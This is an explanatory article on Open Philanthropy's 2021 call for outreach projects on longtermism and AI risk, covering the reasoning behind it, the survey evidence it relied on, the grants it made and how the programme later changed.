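# Open Philanthropy's 2021 call for longtermist and AI risk outreach projects

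## What the call asked for

On 16 July 2021 the American grantmaker Open Philanthropy published a call for proposals for projects to grow "the community of people motivated to improve the long-term future". Two of its staff, Asya Bergal and Claire Zabel, wrote the call, *Open Philanthropy is seeking proposals for outreach projects* (2021). They posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site, and put a copy on LessWrong, an older forum about rationality and AI. They offered to fund programmes for gifted people aged 15 to 25, and ways of bringing good books, videos, podcasts and courses to large audiences.

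Outreach here means introducing new people to a set of ideas or helping them start working on them. Direct work is the research or policy work that these people might go on to do. Zabel, who led the team behind the call, made the same distinction in *Update from Open Philanthropy's Longtermist EA Movement-Building team* (2022). She wrote that Open Philanthropy's other longtermist teams tried to make progress on the problems themselves, while hers tried to increase the number of people able to do so.

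### The grantmaker and its reasons

Open Philanthropy studies causes and recommends where donors should put their money. Its founding and largest donor is Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The organisation renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. In the press release for the change, Coefficient Giving (2025) said it had given more than $4 billion since 2014. In *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022*, its joint chief executives, Holden Karnofsky and Alexander Berger, reported over $400 million in recommended grants for 2021, the year of the call. Of this, $300 million was for charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for cheap, well-tested ways to help people in poor countries.

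The same budget funds malaria nets and work on the far future because of effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to look for the ways of doing the most good. They disagree about what those ways are. *Effective altruism in depth*, an introduction on the movement's website, gives examples ranging from bednets and cage-free eggs to pandemic prevention and AI research. Some members are longtermists. The philosopher William MacAskill, who helped settle the term, defines longtermism in *'Longtermism'* (2019) as the view that influencing the long-term future for the better is a key moral priority of our time. He uses "strong longtermism" for the view that it is the top priority. The usual argument is that people who will live centuries from now matter as much as people alive today, that there could be enormously many of them, and that some things people do now may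 predictably change how their lives go or whether anyone is alive then at all.

AI came under this heading because a failure might be severe and lasting. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes a possible future in which machines outperform humans in nearly all intellectual domains, and in which misuse, accidents or harm to society could amount to a global catastrophe. If people permanently lost control of such systems, every later generation would live with the result. That is the longtermist reason for concern, but not the only one, since a catastrophe on that scale would also kill or harm people now alive.

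In June 2021, a month before the call, Karnofsky announced in *Open Philanthropy's New Co-CEO* that the organization was dividing its work between longtermist and other causes. Berger took global health, farm animal welfare and several other causes. Karnofsky kept AI risk, biosecurity and the effort to increase the number of people who want to safeguard the long-run future, which the call was part of. He said his side judged grants by something like how much they raised the probability of a very long-lasting, positive future. He conceded that some of the premises behind such grants might not become clear for decades.

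An open call was somewhat unusual for Open Philanthropy. It found most of its grants through its own searches and contacts, and its page for applicants told people to expect very few unsolicited proposals to succeed. During 2021 it began to set up programmes that anyone could apply to, hoping to find projects it would otherwise have missed.

### Programmes for young people

Bergal and Zabel defined "particularly promising" young people as those who might become good at research, rising to the top of institutions, founding organisations, communicating ideas or building communities. They expected these people to be unusually gifted in science and mathematics, economics, philosophy, writing, speaking or debate. The careers they had in mind included research on AI alignment (making AI systems reliably do what their designers intend), work on the dangers of synthetic biology, senior posts in national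 security, and writing or speaking about the relevant ideas.

The call was open to programmes of any form, including camps, scholarships, fellowships, seminars, conferences, workshops and retreats. Bergal and Zabel thought the best would teach effective altruism, rationality, longtermism, global catastrophic risks or something close to these, and would let interested participants meet people already working in the field. One model they named was SPARC, a two-week American summer programme in applied reasoning for top high school students, for which Open Philanthropy had earlier recommended a renewal grant of $560,000 over two years. Another was its European counterpart, the European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR). The programme's *What is ESPR* (2021) describes it as a workshop for mathematically talented students aged 16 to 19, covering subjects that include game theory, cryptography,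 logic and AI safety. They also named summer research programmes at Stanford and Oxford and a recent debating championship on effective altruism.

Bergal and Zabel wanted these programmes to be selective and, eventually, very large. They thought a summer school worked best when it took highly promising students, whom organisers could identify by Olympiad results, test scores or competitive awards. They also especially encouraged ideas that could reach hundreds to tens of thousands of people a year. It is not obvious how a camp where working researchers talk to teenagers could grow to that size. They dealt with this mostly by advising teams without much of a track record to run a small pilot, improve it and find the right audience before expanding. They were also keen to reach people who lived far from where longtermists gather, and to have staff who could discuss new ideas with young people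 while respecting their independence of mind. They called this kind of outreach sensitive and warned that a bad programme could do harm.

### Content for large audiences

The other half of the call was for projects that spread "high-quality, nuanced content". Podcasts, YouTube channels, magazines, blogs, free online courses and books, including fiction, were eligible. Bergal and Zabel gave as examples the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers that do good; Robert Miles's YouTube channel on AI alignment; and Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox. They also asked for work in major languages other than English, preferably by native speakers, because readers of those languages had had fewer chances to come across the ideas.

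Applicants could propose to promote existing work, with its creators' permission, instead of creating something new. Bergal and Zabel suspected that for many people this would be the better use of effort. They based this partly on a survey Open Philanthropy had recently run, in which respondents credited a few well-known writers with a large influence on their careers. Finding more readers for a book that has already changed what people do takes money and some marketing skill, and more people can do that than can write another book like it.

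Both halves served a broader aim of making effective altruism, longtermism and related ideas a routine part of conversation in intellectual circles. Bergal and Zabel thought this was achievable, and they wanted projects that would run for many years.

### The invented examples

Bergal and Zabel made up ten example projects, five of each kind. The first was a free two-week summer school in Oxford for promising high school students. It could be structured like SPARC and ESPR, but cover longtermism more explicitly and take a wider range of gifted students. They chose Oxford because many longtermists worked there and could teach, and because a paid trip there would appeal to teenagers.

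Another idea combined a one-week summer programme on effective altruism in Berkeley with a $20,000 merit scholarship for undergraduates. The application would be part of the outreach, since candidates would have to engage seriously with the ideas to write an essay and get through an interview. These requirements would also help to weed out those who only wanted the money. Bergal and Zabel thought the programme might do the most good just before students began their degrees, because they could then strengthen the effective altruism groups at top universities. They gave no cohort size, but scholarships for fifty students would come to $1 million, excluding the cost of running the programme.

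The content examples were mostly shorter. One was a website that would send free printed books, e-books or audiobooks about doing an outsized amount of good to anyone who asked from a US college (.edu) email address. An existing service, EA Books Direct, could handle the books, so the founder would only need to design and advertise the site. Bergal and Zabel wrote a single line about a free online course on AI safety and did not specify its length, level or teacher.

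Open Philanthropy also suggested advertising episodes of the 80,000 Hours podcast on social media to maximise downloads. One reader of the LessWrong copy had already bought advertisements for AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, in a podcast app, and put the cost at about $5 per subscriber. That is cheap, but subscribing to a podcast is a much smaller step than changing career.

Bergal and Zabel offered the ten examples "as inspiration, not as instructions", and did not expect any of them to work exactly as written. Founders usually have to rework a plan several times before they know what is feasible, and Bergal and Zabel said they hadn't done that work.

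### How to apply

Applicants began by submitting a brief pre-proposal through an online form. Bergal and Zabel asked people to have a low bar for submitting, and anyone with several ideas could send a pre-proposal for each. If the team liked a project, it would invite the applicant to send more information. People who were unsure about founding anything could ask for money to explore an idea, and the team was willing to pay for up to three months of full-time planning. It might also offer some applicants introductions to possible collaborators, comments on their strategy or legal help. It intended to answer everyone within two months.

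Applicants could choose on the same form to share their proposal with two smaller funders that had expressed interest, the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund. The funders overlapped somewhat, as Bergal has also chaired the Long-Term Future Fund.

Bergal and Zabel encouraged proposals that would need annual budgets of millions of dollars, including plans to expand projects that were still small. When a forum reader, Brian Tan, asked how much Open Philanthropy would give in total each year, Bergal replied that there was "no set maximum". She expected the limit to be the number of sufficiently promising applications, not the cost. The application form had no deadline. It would stay open until the team decided that the programme wasn't worth running or that it had funded enough, and the team promised at least a month's notice before closing it. Thirteen months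 later the form was still open, and Bergal and Zabel's colleague Eli Rose (2022), in *[AMA] Open Philanthropy is still seeking proposals for outreach and community-building projects*, reminded readers about it.

A second form was for people who did not want to start a project but would join someone else's, full-time or part-time. The team would put them in touch with project leaders where it saw a good fit.

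These terms were generous and loose. Bergal and Zabel described in some detail the people and projects they hoped for, but they published no scoring system and asked for no particular measure of success. Much therefore depended on the judgement of a small team.

### How much of it was about AI

AI safety was one of several subjects in the 2021 call, although one of the two programmes that eventually replaced it was Open Philanthropy's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*. Only two of the call's ten invented examples were specifically about AI safety: the online course and a monthly workshop for computer science undergraduates. A third, a magazine on technologies that might transform civilisation, would almost certainly have covered AI. The other seven dealt with longtermism or effective altruism in general, or with other subjects. One was a monthly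 four-day workshop on probability, estimation and cognitive biases. Another was an autumn talk at top universities about careers in defending against biological catastrophes, which Bergal and Zabel thought students would be more receptive to with COVID-19 fresh in their memories. Still, AI alignment research came first in their list of hoped-for careers.

In a call separate from the outreach one, Open Philanthropy offered up to $1 million over two years for technical research on aligning deep learning systems. Bergal (2021) posted that call in October 2021, in *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP*.

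Longtermism united this mixture of projects, and Bergal and Zabel acknowledged in a footnote how far they had relied on it. They thought such outreach might also help other causes within effective altruism, but their team had not worked out how valuable it looked from a non-longtermist viewpoint and did not plan to focus on that question. A reader who cares mainly about global poverty would therefore need a separate argument for the spending. Open Philanthropy later loosened the wording on its own page for the call, where it sought young people who might "reduce global catastrophic risks or otherwise improve the long-term future". Someone who is not a longtermist could also want to reduce those risks.

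## The case for paying for outreach

Zabel's team paid for outreach because it believed that good people had become harder to find than money. In 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021), published the same month as the call, Benjamin Todd estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion to effective altruism and that the movement had some 7,400 active members, or roughly $6 million per member. He thought the money had grown by about 37% a year since 2015, and the membership by only 10 to 20% a year since 2018. Todd called all these numbers extremely rough and said he had mostly estimated them off the top of his head.

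About $16.5 billion of the total belonged to the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. Without that money, Todd's figures come to about $4 million per member, so the collapse weakened the argument but didn't reverse it.

The shortage Todd described was also limited to people who could think of large projects, run them or judge grants. He would usually prefer one more such person to a donor giving $3 million a year, and often to one giving $10 million. But he estimated that organisations advertised about 240 supporting jobs a year, while perhaps 1,000 members at the start of their careers wanted one. Outreach to students first adds more applicants for those jobs, and produces leaders only years later.

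The same pattern held in AI safety five years later. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of organisations' publications about hiring, projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026. Many of these fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Meanwhile, employers struggle to find experienced operations staff and grantmakers, as well as senior researchers who can supervise the newcomers.

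Zabel concluded from the shortage in 2022 that her team should try to save committed people's time, even where that meant spending more money. A careers adviser at 80,000 Hours can help a student change career plans at modest cost, but this takes hours of an expert's time. A scholarship costs more for each career changed but takes less expert time. That August, Rose said that the number and quality of applications, not funding, limited the outreach programme.

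Todd also roughly estimated the value of a member's career at $1 million to $10 million, assuming 20 more years of work worth $50,000 to $500,000 a year. Even at the low end, one person who took up a career she would otherwise have missed would be worth as much as fifty of the $20,000 scholarships the call suggested. However, Todd noted that a few exceptional people account for much of the average, so a typical recruit would be worth less than the average.

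### The multiplier

Bergal (2026) set out the basic argument for this spending in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. Capacity building is the team's later name for outreach, training and support that increase the number of people working on catastrophic risks. If someone takes a little time away from direct work and uses it to get an equally talented friend into direct work for life, she almost doubles what she achieves, because two careers now go into the problem. Bergal called this the naive version of the argument. Whether it holds depends on how good the person's forgone direct work would have been, and on how easily that person can persuade equally talented people.

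Suppose a researcher gives up one year of her own work to recruit one person. The gain, measured in years of work at her level, is L × a × (1 − p), where L is the number of years the recruit stays, a is the recruit's ability relative to hers, and p is the chance that the recruit would have come anyway.

| Illustrative assumptions (each row keeps the changes above it) | Years gained for one year spent |
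|---|---|
| Equally able recruit, stays 20 years, would never have come otherwise | 20 |
| 80% chance that the recruit would have come anyway | 4 |
| Recruit is half as productive as the recruiter | 2 |
| Recruit leaves after 10 years | 1 |

In the last row, the researcher would have done at least as much good by staying at her desk, and none of the assumptions behind that result is extreme.

The calculation also leaves out two advantages of outreach. First, recruiters rarely work on one person at a time. If a year's work on a summer camp for fifty students produces two recruits as unpromising as the one in the last row, the camp is still better than a year of direct work. Second, recruits can switch to more important problems. Someone who took up effective altruism in 2015 to work on one problem could have moved to a more important one by 2020, whereas direct work already done in 2015 can't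 be redirected.

For people who would have entered the field anyway, the gain from outreach is any time it saves them. Julian Hazell, then a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, told Bergal that a career grant and a fellowship had got him into AI governance much faster, but that he would probably have ended up there anyway. His colleague Catherine Brewer guessed that friends at Oxford had made her take AI safety seriously about six months sooner. Gaining six months is well worth a few conversations, but it is a fortieth of a 20-year career.

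MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, reports that 80% of its pre-2025 participants went on to work in the field. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* says fellowships as a whole are unlikely to do better, and gives reasons to think that short or remote ones do worse. It also notes that a programme that admits only people already committed to the field will keep more of them, but has less room to change what anyone does.

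Even a large multiplier cannot justify recruiting forever, because recruits who only recruit others never work on the problem itself. In *How valuable is movement growth?*, Owen Cotton-Barratt modelled how awareness of a movement and inclination to join it change over time. He concluded that effects on growth matter a great deal while a movement is young, and that direct work is usually better once the movement is relatively mature. In 2021 Todd thought that only about 10% of US graduates had heard of effective altruism, which would make it a young movement.

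Good direct work also attracts people. A new research result gives others something to build on, and a new organisation creates jobs for people who would never found one. Zabel thought that high-quality direct work could be as effective at recruiting as outreach. A comparison of the two should therefore count the people direct work brings in.

### The 2020 survey

This case fails if careers are too haphazard for outreach to influence. Open Philanthropy had tried to find out before it issued the call, by surveying people who were doing longtermist work or were interested in it about what had led them there. The survey ran from September to November 2020, and Rose (2021) published the results in *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* after the call had gone out.

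The survey was by invitation only. Rose and Zabel asked advisers in fields such as AI safety and biosecurity to recommend people whose careers looked especially valuable, and Zabel then adjusted the list. Open Philanthropy invited 242 people, offered each of them $200, and received 217 replies. That response rate, about 90%, is very high for a questionnaire that probably took three hours, and it leaves little room for bias from people who declined. But the sample still depended on whom the advisers thought to recommend, and some advisers worked at organisations that the questionnaire asked about.

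Respondents first listed whatever had most increased the good they expected to do, and picked their top four. They then rated 34 organisations, writers, groups and forums. Open Philanthropy gave 1 point for "slightly helped", 3 for "helped" and 10 for "helped a lot", and subtracted the same amounts for hindrance. It also counted how often people mentioned each influence in their free-text answers, and asked them to choose their top three from the list of 34. So "impact" in these results means what respondents believed had helped them. A second set of advisers guessed the value of each respondent's career, and Rose calculated most results both with and without weighting by those guesses.

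Among the 34 influences, organisations accounted for 60 to 70% of the reported impact, written work and other content for 20 to 30%, and groups and discussion platforms for 10 to 20%. When Rose used the top-four answers to include conversations and other direct contact with particular people, that contact accounted for about 30% and the organisations' share fell to 40%. University groups accounted for 65 to 75% of the impact of all effective altruism groups. Groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard accounted for 44% without the weights and 53% with them.

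Rose had thought beforehand that a few projects might prove more than 100 times as influential as the rest, but the gaps were smaller. The highest-scoring influences received about 40 times as many points as the lowest, and none received more than 10% of the total. This suggested that many kinds of project might be worth funding.

The answers depended a good deal on how the question was asked. Open Philanthropy ranked first or second when respondents chose from the list, but 13th or 15th when they answered unprompted. It ran the survey and could see who had written what, and Rose suggested mostly ignoring its rank. Local and student groups ranked first or joint first unprompted, but fourth or seventh from the list. Rose read a sample of 50 replies closely and found about a fifth inconsistent: people chose a top influence from the list that they had left out of their own top four, ahead of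 one they had included. He recommended giving the four measures about equal weight and treating the results in general with some suspicion.

### How the call used it

Bergal and Zabel based the half of the call about young people mainly on respondents' answers about age. On average, respondents had first encountered effective altruism or related ideas at 20, and thought 16 would have been the best age to do so. About a quarter had encountered them by 18, although few projects aimed at that age group. Many wished they had known about the ideas before university, when they could still have chosen a different subject. The strong showing of university groups also supported outreach to young people.

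The preferred age of 16 is a rough figure, because respondents wrote free-text answers that Rose converted into numbers. He counted "in high school" as 16 and "the earlier the better" as 12, and three people said they should have heard of the ideas at birth. Of the respondents, 82% gave an answer, and only five people wished they had come across the ideas later. Rose acknowledged that people may like to think they were always sympathetic, or may project their present beliefs onto their younger selves. Allowing for this, he still thought the answers made high-school outreach look more promising.

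The bigger difficulty is that people who have built their careers on an idea will tend to wish they had found it sooner. People who heard about it as teenagers and were bored weren't asked. The quarter who found the ideas by 18 are better evidence that teenagers can take an interest. But if they found them when hardly anyone was trying to reach teenagers, others like them may not need a summer camp. Bergal and Zabel also noted that some earlier high-school projects had reported less success, but they gave this little weight because those projects had been less selective than the ones they wanted to fund.

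The university figures need a similar discount. Rose noted that a fair number of respondents had founded or run the groups they credited. Running a group may well have deepened their commitment, but students who start one are already keen. The groups at the four leading universities were also older than many others, so they had had more time to build up successes.

For the content half, the call relied on three writers: Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*; Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality; and the moral philosopher Peter Singer. Each writer's work was among the top ten sources of impact on several measures. On one measure, Bostrom's writing had 68% as much impact as the top organisation and 75% as much as the runner-up. When asked how they would attract people like themselves, 8% of respondents gave answers implying that showing them the ideas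 would be enough.

These scores are very high for individual authors, and they support the call's advice to promote proven work. They are weaker evidence for commissioning new work, because Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Singer are among the most successful writers the movement has had. A new magazine would be unlikely to reach even a tenth of their readers. The comparison with organisations also uses total influence and ignores cost, so a book already in print could be better value for money than its score suggests.

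### The 2023 survey and the personal accounts

The team ran a similar survey in 2023, and Bergal published some of its results in March 2026. The 329 respondents each listed their top four influences unprompted, and 60% included a programme or organisation that her team was funding. University groups appeared on 25% of the lists, 80,000 Hours on 20%, the EA Global and EAGx conferences on 12% and Yudkowsky's writing on 11%.

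The 60% is harder to interpret than the other figures. Open Philanthropy funded so many of the organisations in this small field that respondents would often have named one of its grantees even if its choices had been mediocre. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* puts Open Philanthropy's share of philanthropic money for AI safety in 2026 at probably well over half. The 25% for university groups doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't depend on who funded them.

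Some of the models for the 2021 call got few mentions here. Seven people named ESPR, the European summer camp, and twelve named Bostrom. Seven could still be a good return for a camp, since camps take few students. Bostrom's twelve can't be compared directly with his 68% in 2020, because the earlier figure was calculated differently.

Bergal warned that the team had found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through organisations that do capacity building, and that respondents may have thought of the team's grantees because they knew who was asking. She also cautioned against treating the answers as current, since they mostly reflected influences from 2020 to 2022.

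She added accounts from nine people whose work she thought valuable, which she said she had partly cherry-picked. They give detail about what might have happened without outreach. Neel Nanda, who became a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, expected to go into finance. He had read Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction at 14, attended ESPR at 17 or 18 and joined the effective altruism group at Cambridge. A call with 80,000 Hours then persuaded him to explore AI safety before he was sure of it, and put him in touch with people working in the field. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, said it definitely wouldn't exist without MATS, where he developed its research plan and found its first staff.

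Accounts like these are strong evidence that outreach sometimes makes a difference, but they are much less useful for estimating how often, because Bergal started with people who had succeeded. They can also lead to double counting. Nanda credited a story, a camp, a student group and a phone call, and perhaps he would have gone into finance if any one of them had been missing. It would then be accurate to credit each of them with his career, but a funder who had paid for all four would have changed only one person's career.

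Bergal also drew a lesson about what to fund. Content is "fairly heavy-tailed": a few works have enormous influence, and most people who make videos or write blogs should expect a modest audience. Programmes and events can have a sizeable effect without being exceptionally good, so a wider range of people can usefully run them. She speculated that people who have only read about the subject online start to see a change of career as a real option when they meet others at the same stage. This fits the large share of credit that conversations received in the 2020 survey. Her claim about content seems at odds with the fairly even spread of influence in that survey, but Rose's list of 34 consisted mostly of things already known to have worked, so it left out the blogs that nobody read.

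### From influence to effect

Both surveys covered people who had joined the field and mostly stayed. Such a survey could find the same 25% whether university groups persuaded one member in five to change career and put nobody off, or persuaded one in five hundred and drove dozens away.

Rose called the reliance on success stories a big limitation, and said the survey could reveal little about people who had started towards longtermist work and then given up, or whom the movement had repelled. For nearly all the influences on the list, less than 10% of the points were negative, but the survey didn't include people who had left in disgust. He also thought that most of the effects dated from 2015 to 2018, several years before the projects that the call would fund.

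He argued in defence that the people he wanted to study are rare, so 217 of them are a substantial fraction of the total. If even five said that something had meaningfully affected them, he thought that was worth knowing. This is a good answer to complaints about the sample size, but it doesn't address the missing dropouts, because a sample of any size would have left them out.

Rose also said that the surveys were one input among many. They were still an influential one. Zabel wrote in 2022 that this survey and some unpublished analysis suggested that past grants were mostly recruiting promising people at reasonable rates. This was one of her reasons for spending less time evaluating grants and more time creating new things to fund. She also worried that her team might come to favour projects with impressive numbers.

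Few people can know what they would have done without a programme, so asking them doesn't settle how much difference it made. A better test would compare the later careers of applicants who narrowly got into a selective programme with those of applicants who narrowly missed. If most of the second group had similar jobs a few years later, the programme's effect on careers would be small. Such a study looks feasible because the fellowships turn away many applicants and selection probably involves a lot of luck.

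The value of the extra careers would still be an open question. The 2020 weights were advisers' guesses, and using them could change the results. OpenAI scored far better with the weights than without them, because its employees tended to have high weights and to say that working there had increased the good they would do.

Bergal argued in 2026 that many new hires at AI safety organisations would do more good by founding capacity-building projects or joining them early. She said she had no rigorous way to compare the two options and was relying on her own and her colleagues' intuitions. She put the claim to Buck Shlegeris, who runs the research organisation Redwood Research. He replied that he didn't know how many of the new hires were capable of doing this, but that those who were should strongly consider it. He was glad of the huge amount of safety research that MATS had helped to produce,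 and found it very unclear whether MATS's approach or Redwood's had done more.

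## What was funded and what became of the programme

The call brought in few usable proposals in its first year. In August 2022, thirteen months after it opened, Eli Rose published Open Philanthropy's account of the results. He counted 94 applications (the introduction to the same post gives 93), of which about 24 seemed to have nothing to do with effective altruism or longtermism. The other 70 fared as follows:

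| Outcome | Applications |
|---|---|
| Funded | 25 |
| Rejected | 28 |
| Referred to the EA Infrastructure Fund or the Long-Term Future Fund | 15 |
| Still under evaluation | 1 |
| Apparently withdrawn | 1 |

Open Philanthropy had therefore funded 36% of the relevant applications. Leaving out the referrals and the last two rows, it had funded 25 of 53, or 47%. Those success rates are high for a grantmaker whose general advice was that very few unsolicited proposals succeed. Rose didn't report whether the other two funds paid for any of the 15 projects referred to them.

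The 25 successful applications received more than $5 million, an average of over $200,000. The typical grant may have been much smaller. One magazine received $730,000, and Rose mentioned that the team had funded some projects with annual budgets in the millions. If the 25 included one grant of $2 million, the other 24 would have averaged about $125,000. Applicants could also ask for a few months' pay to test an idea. Rose did not publish the median grant or a full list of grants.

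Rose expected the programme to remain limited by applications, not money, for the foreseeable future. It had received 70 relevant applications in thirteen months, little more than one a week, which fits that view. But the number of grants also depended on the team's standard for funding. With a lower bar, the team would have funded some of the 28 projects it rejected, and Rose gave no details of those projects that would let an outsider judge whether the bar was in the right place.

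### The call within the team's budget

The roughly $5 million that went to the call's applicants was less than a tenth of what the team committed in the call's first year. Claire Zabel reported in March 2022 that the team had committed about $17 million in 2019, $26 million in 2020 and $60 million in 2021. By 10 March it had committed more than $65 million for 2022, all of it within the call's first year, although this included some unusually large grants and some money that other grantmakers had yet to hand out.

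The call was one of several the team was running. Others offered money for new university courses, people early in their careers and undergraduate scholarships. Zabel hoped to double the team's giving several more times if she could hire enough good grantmakers. In 2025 the team gave over $150 million, about two and a half times its 2021 commitments.

Zabel warned against reading much into such totals. She thought the best tenth of the team's grants did at least ten times as much good per dollar as the worst tenth, even among grants worth making. She also said she would be "a lot more pessimistic" about much of the team's work if the longtermist community did not start growing faster within a year or two. This was a useful test, but FTX collapsed eight months later and hurt the movement's finances and public standing, so slow growth after that would have been hard to blame on the grants.

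### Four of the projects

Rose gave four examples of what the call had funded: a magazine, an essay contest, a summer camp and translation work. He chose them to show variety and said they were not representative.

The magazine, *Asterisk*, has the clearest record. Open Philanthropy recommended the $730,000 in January 2022 to incubate and launch it as a quarterly, with Clara Collier in charge. It added $937,231 in April 2023 and $1,134,769 in May 2024 (*Obelus — Asterisk*). The three grants total about $2.8 million, but Rose's account connects only the first to the call. The first two went through Effective Ventures Foundation USA, a charity that housed several effective altruism projects, and the third went to the magazine's own non-profit, Obelus.

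As of late 2026, Asterisk publishes four themed print issues a year and a blog, and sells copies in bookshops and newsstands across the United States. It lists donors, subscriptions and a grant from Coefficient Giving as its sources of money, without giving their proportions or its number of subscribers, so it is hard to tell whether the magazine could survive without its first funder. It has raised some money elsewhere. *Asterisk Magazine*, a page on Manifund, a site where donors back individual projects, lists $70,000 in donations for an AI blogging fellowship.

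Rose had described *Asterisk* as a magazine of ideas from in and around effective altruism. The editors now call it the little magazine of the San Francisco Bay Area, and mention both a debate about AI and economic growth and a personal essay on cults. This change may suit the call's aim of bringing these ideas into ordinary intellectual conversation, since a general magazine can reach people who would not read one about effective altruism. The broader range also makes the magazine's effect on anyone's career even harder to trace.

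The Eon Essay Contest was a cheaper project in which students read *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord's book about risks to humanity's long-term potential, and wrote up to 1,200 words on it. *Announcing a Student Essay Contest on The Precipice* invited high school, undergraduate and graduate students from any country, offered a top prize of $15,000 and promised free copies to students who couldn't otherwise get the book. The organiser, Neha Singh, particularly wanted entrants who had never heard of effective altruism or longtermism. She also offered to send entrants information about outreach programmes run by other people.

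Singh received two grants totalling $195,470 in October 2021. According to Open Philanthropy's *Eon Essay Contest — The Precipice Essay Contest (2021)*, the money was for prizes, books and contractors to read the essays. Good Ventures lists a further $73,000 for the next contest and, in *Eon Essay Contest — The Precipice Essay Contest (2024)*, another $76,382 in March 2024. The two renewals suggest that the funder was reasonably satisfied, although each was for less than half the original amount. Neither Singh nor Open Philanthropy has published an account of what the entrants did afterwards. In its *Eon Essay Contest* entry, the scholarship directory Appily lists the contest as closed to applications, which could mean that it has ended or only that it is between rounds.

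The Apollo Fellowship was a summer camp for competitive debaters in high school or their first year of college, run by Jason Xiao and Sam Huang. It closely resembled the first of the call's invented examples. A student's account on the website of St Peter's (2022), an Australian school, describes a free two-week camp in Oxford for 30 students from around the world. Applicants submitted their debating and academic records, wrote three essays and had an hour-long interview. Open Philanthropy recommended four grants to the camp, totalling about $321,838. The cost per student was nearly $11,000 if all of that went to the 2022 camp, and lower if it also paid for later camps. The organisers have published no follow-up of the students, and it is unclear whether the camp still runs.

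Rose's last example was funding for Ramiro Peres of EA Brazil and Luis Costigan of EA Japan to translate articles, essays and videos about effective altruism into Portuguese and Japanese, including the reading for an introductory course. Rose did not give the amounts, and there are no public figures on how many people have used the translations. Open Philanthropy also recommended $653,072 to Tlön, a translation organisation, for similar work that included texts on AI safety, but it did not attribute that grant to the call.

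None of these projects appears in the 2023 survey's table of influences, whose smallest entries had five respondents, but this is only weak evidence that they had little influence. A 17-year-old who went to the Oxford camp in 2022 was probably still a student at the time of the survey, and a sixth of that year's intake would have had to respond for the camp to get five mentions. *Asterisk* was also very new. A survey in the late 2020s would be a much fairer test, especially if the funder contacted the people who attended or entered, whatever they are doing now.

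### From community growth to capacity building

FTX collapsed in November 2022, three months after Rose said money was not the constraint. Its founders had set up a charity, the FTX Future Fund, which had been running its own open round for longtermist projects. Berger reported in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that Open Philanthropy had responded with a programme that the Future Fund's grantees could apply to.

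A fall in the stock market cut Open Philanthropy's own available assets by almost half during 2022. Its grants still rose to over $650 million that year, but Berger wrote that choices between causes had become much more direct. Until then, longtermist spending had been limited mainly by the supply of good projects. Now a larger outreach budget would more plainly mean less money for something else, such as malaria prevention, and Open Philanthropy began to reconsider how it divided its money between longtermist work and other causes.

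According to CEARCH, a research group that studies how effective altruists should set priorities, the team's grant spending tripled between 2021, when it issued the call, and 2022. In 2023, after FTX collapsed, it fell to twice the 2021 level. CEARCH left out FTX's own grants because the bankrupt company's creditors were still trying to recover that money. The figures therefore understate the loss to organisations that had relied on both funders.

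The team changed its name in the same period. Zabel called it the Longtermist EA Movement-Building team in March 2022, and Rose called it "Longtermist Effective Altruism Community Growth" that August. Berger's review still described its work as community growth in 2023. By the Eon grant in March 2024, the heading was "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building", with no mention of longtermism or effective altruism.

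The work had started to shift towards AI safety by August 2022, when Rose published a list of projects he hoped to see. Some aimed specifically to bring people into AI safety research, and he invited university AI safety groups to apply to a related programme. He also asked for retreats and writing about rationality. Zabel wanted to expand this work too, because she feared that newcomers were adopting the movement's beliefs without learning how to criticise them. Within two years, some of the best-known rationality programmes were about to lose their funding.

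### The Good Ventures exit

In June 2024 Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's largest donor, announced that it was leaving "a handful of sub-causes", which made up less than 5% of its annual giving and less than 10% of any one focus area. It also no longer planned to enter new causes in the near term. The foundation said that it had expanded too fast, that each cause took up a good deal of its leaders' time, and that it wanted to concentrate on work they felt more committed to. It said the decision was its own, not that of Open Philanthropy's staff, and did not reflect on the value of the grantees' work.

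Open Philanthropy apologised to the affected grantees for the surprise. It told readers that its staff would have a higher bar for recommending grants, and that relying so heavily on one funder was a structural risk, especially in work on global catastrophes. Neither Open Philanthropy nor Good Ventures published a list of the sub-causes that were cut. Effective Altruism Forum readers who knew of some of the cuts named wild animal welfare, invertebrates and the moral status of digital minds. Open Philanthropy confirmed only that Good Ventures did not plan to fund work on the moral status of digital minds.

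Moskovitz gave his reasons in the comments. He said that every cause took attention and political influence and caused him stress, as well as requiring money. His capacity for these other demands was more limited than his money, and he found it harder to take them on where he lacked conviction. He had disagreed with the results of too many grants to trust the community by default, and he did not trust Open Philanthropy's judgement enough either. He wrote that if rationalists wanted a free hand, they should look for funders who believed more in their way of doing things. He didn't want to discover that he had paid for a platform for somebody he loathed. Readers kept summarising these reasons as a worry about public relations, and he objected that this description was too narrow.

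Grant records show some of the effect on the summer camps that the call had held up as models. Good Ventures' *Center for Applied Rationality — SPARC (2022)* lists $700,000 over two years from August 2022 for SPARC, the American camp. Open Philanthropy's *SPARC — General Support* lists an "exit grant" of $180,000 in August 2024, two months after the announcement. SPARC's European counterpart, ESPR, had earlier received $4,715,000 from Open Philanthropy, partly for an alumni residency in London. In 2024 Open Philanthropy gave FABRIC, the Prague non-profit that runs ESPR, $582,000, which it also called an exit grant and which was enough for about a year.

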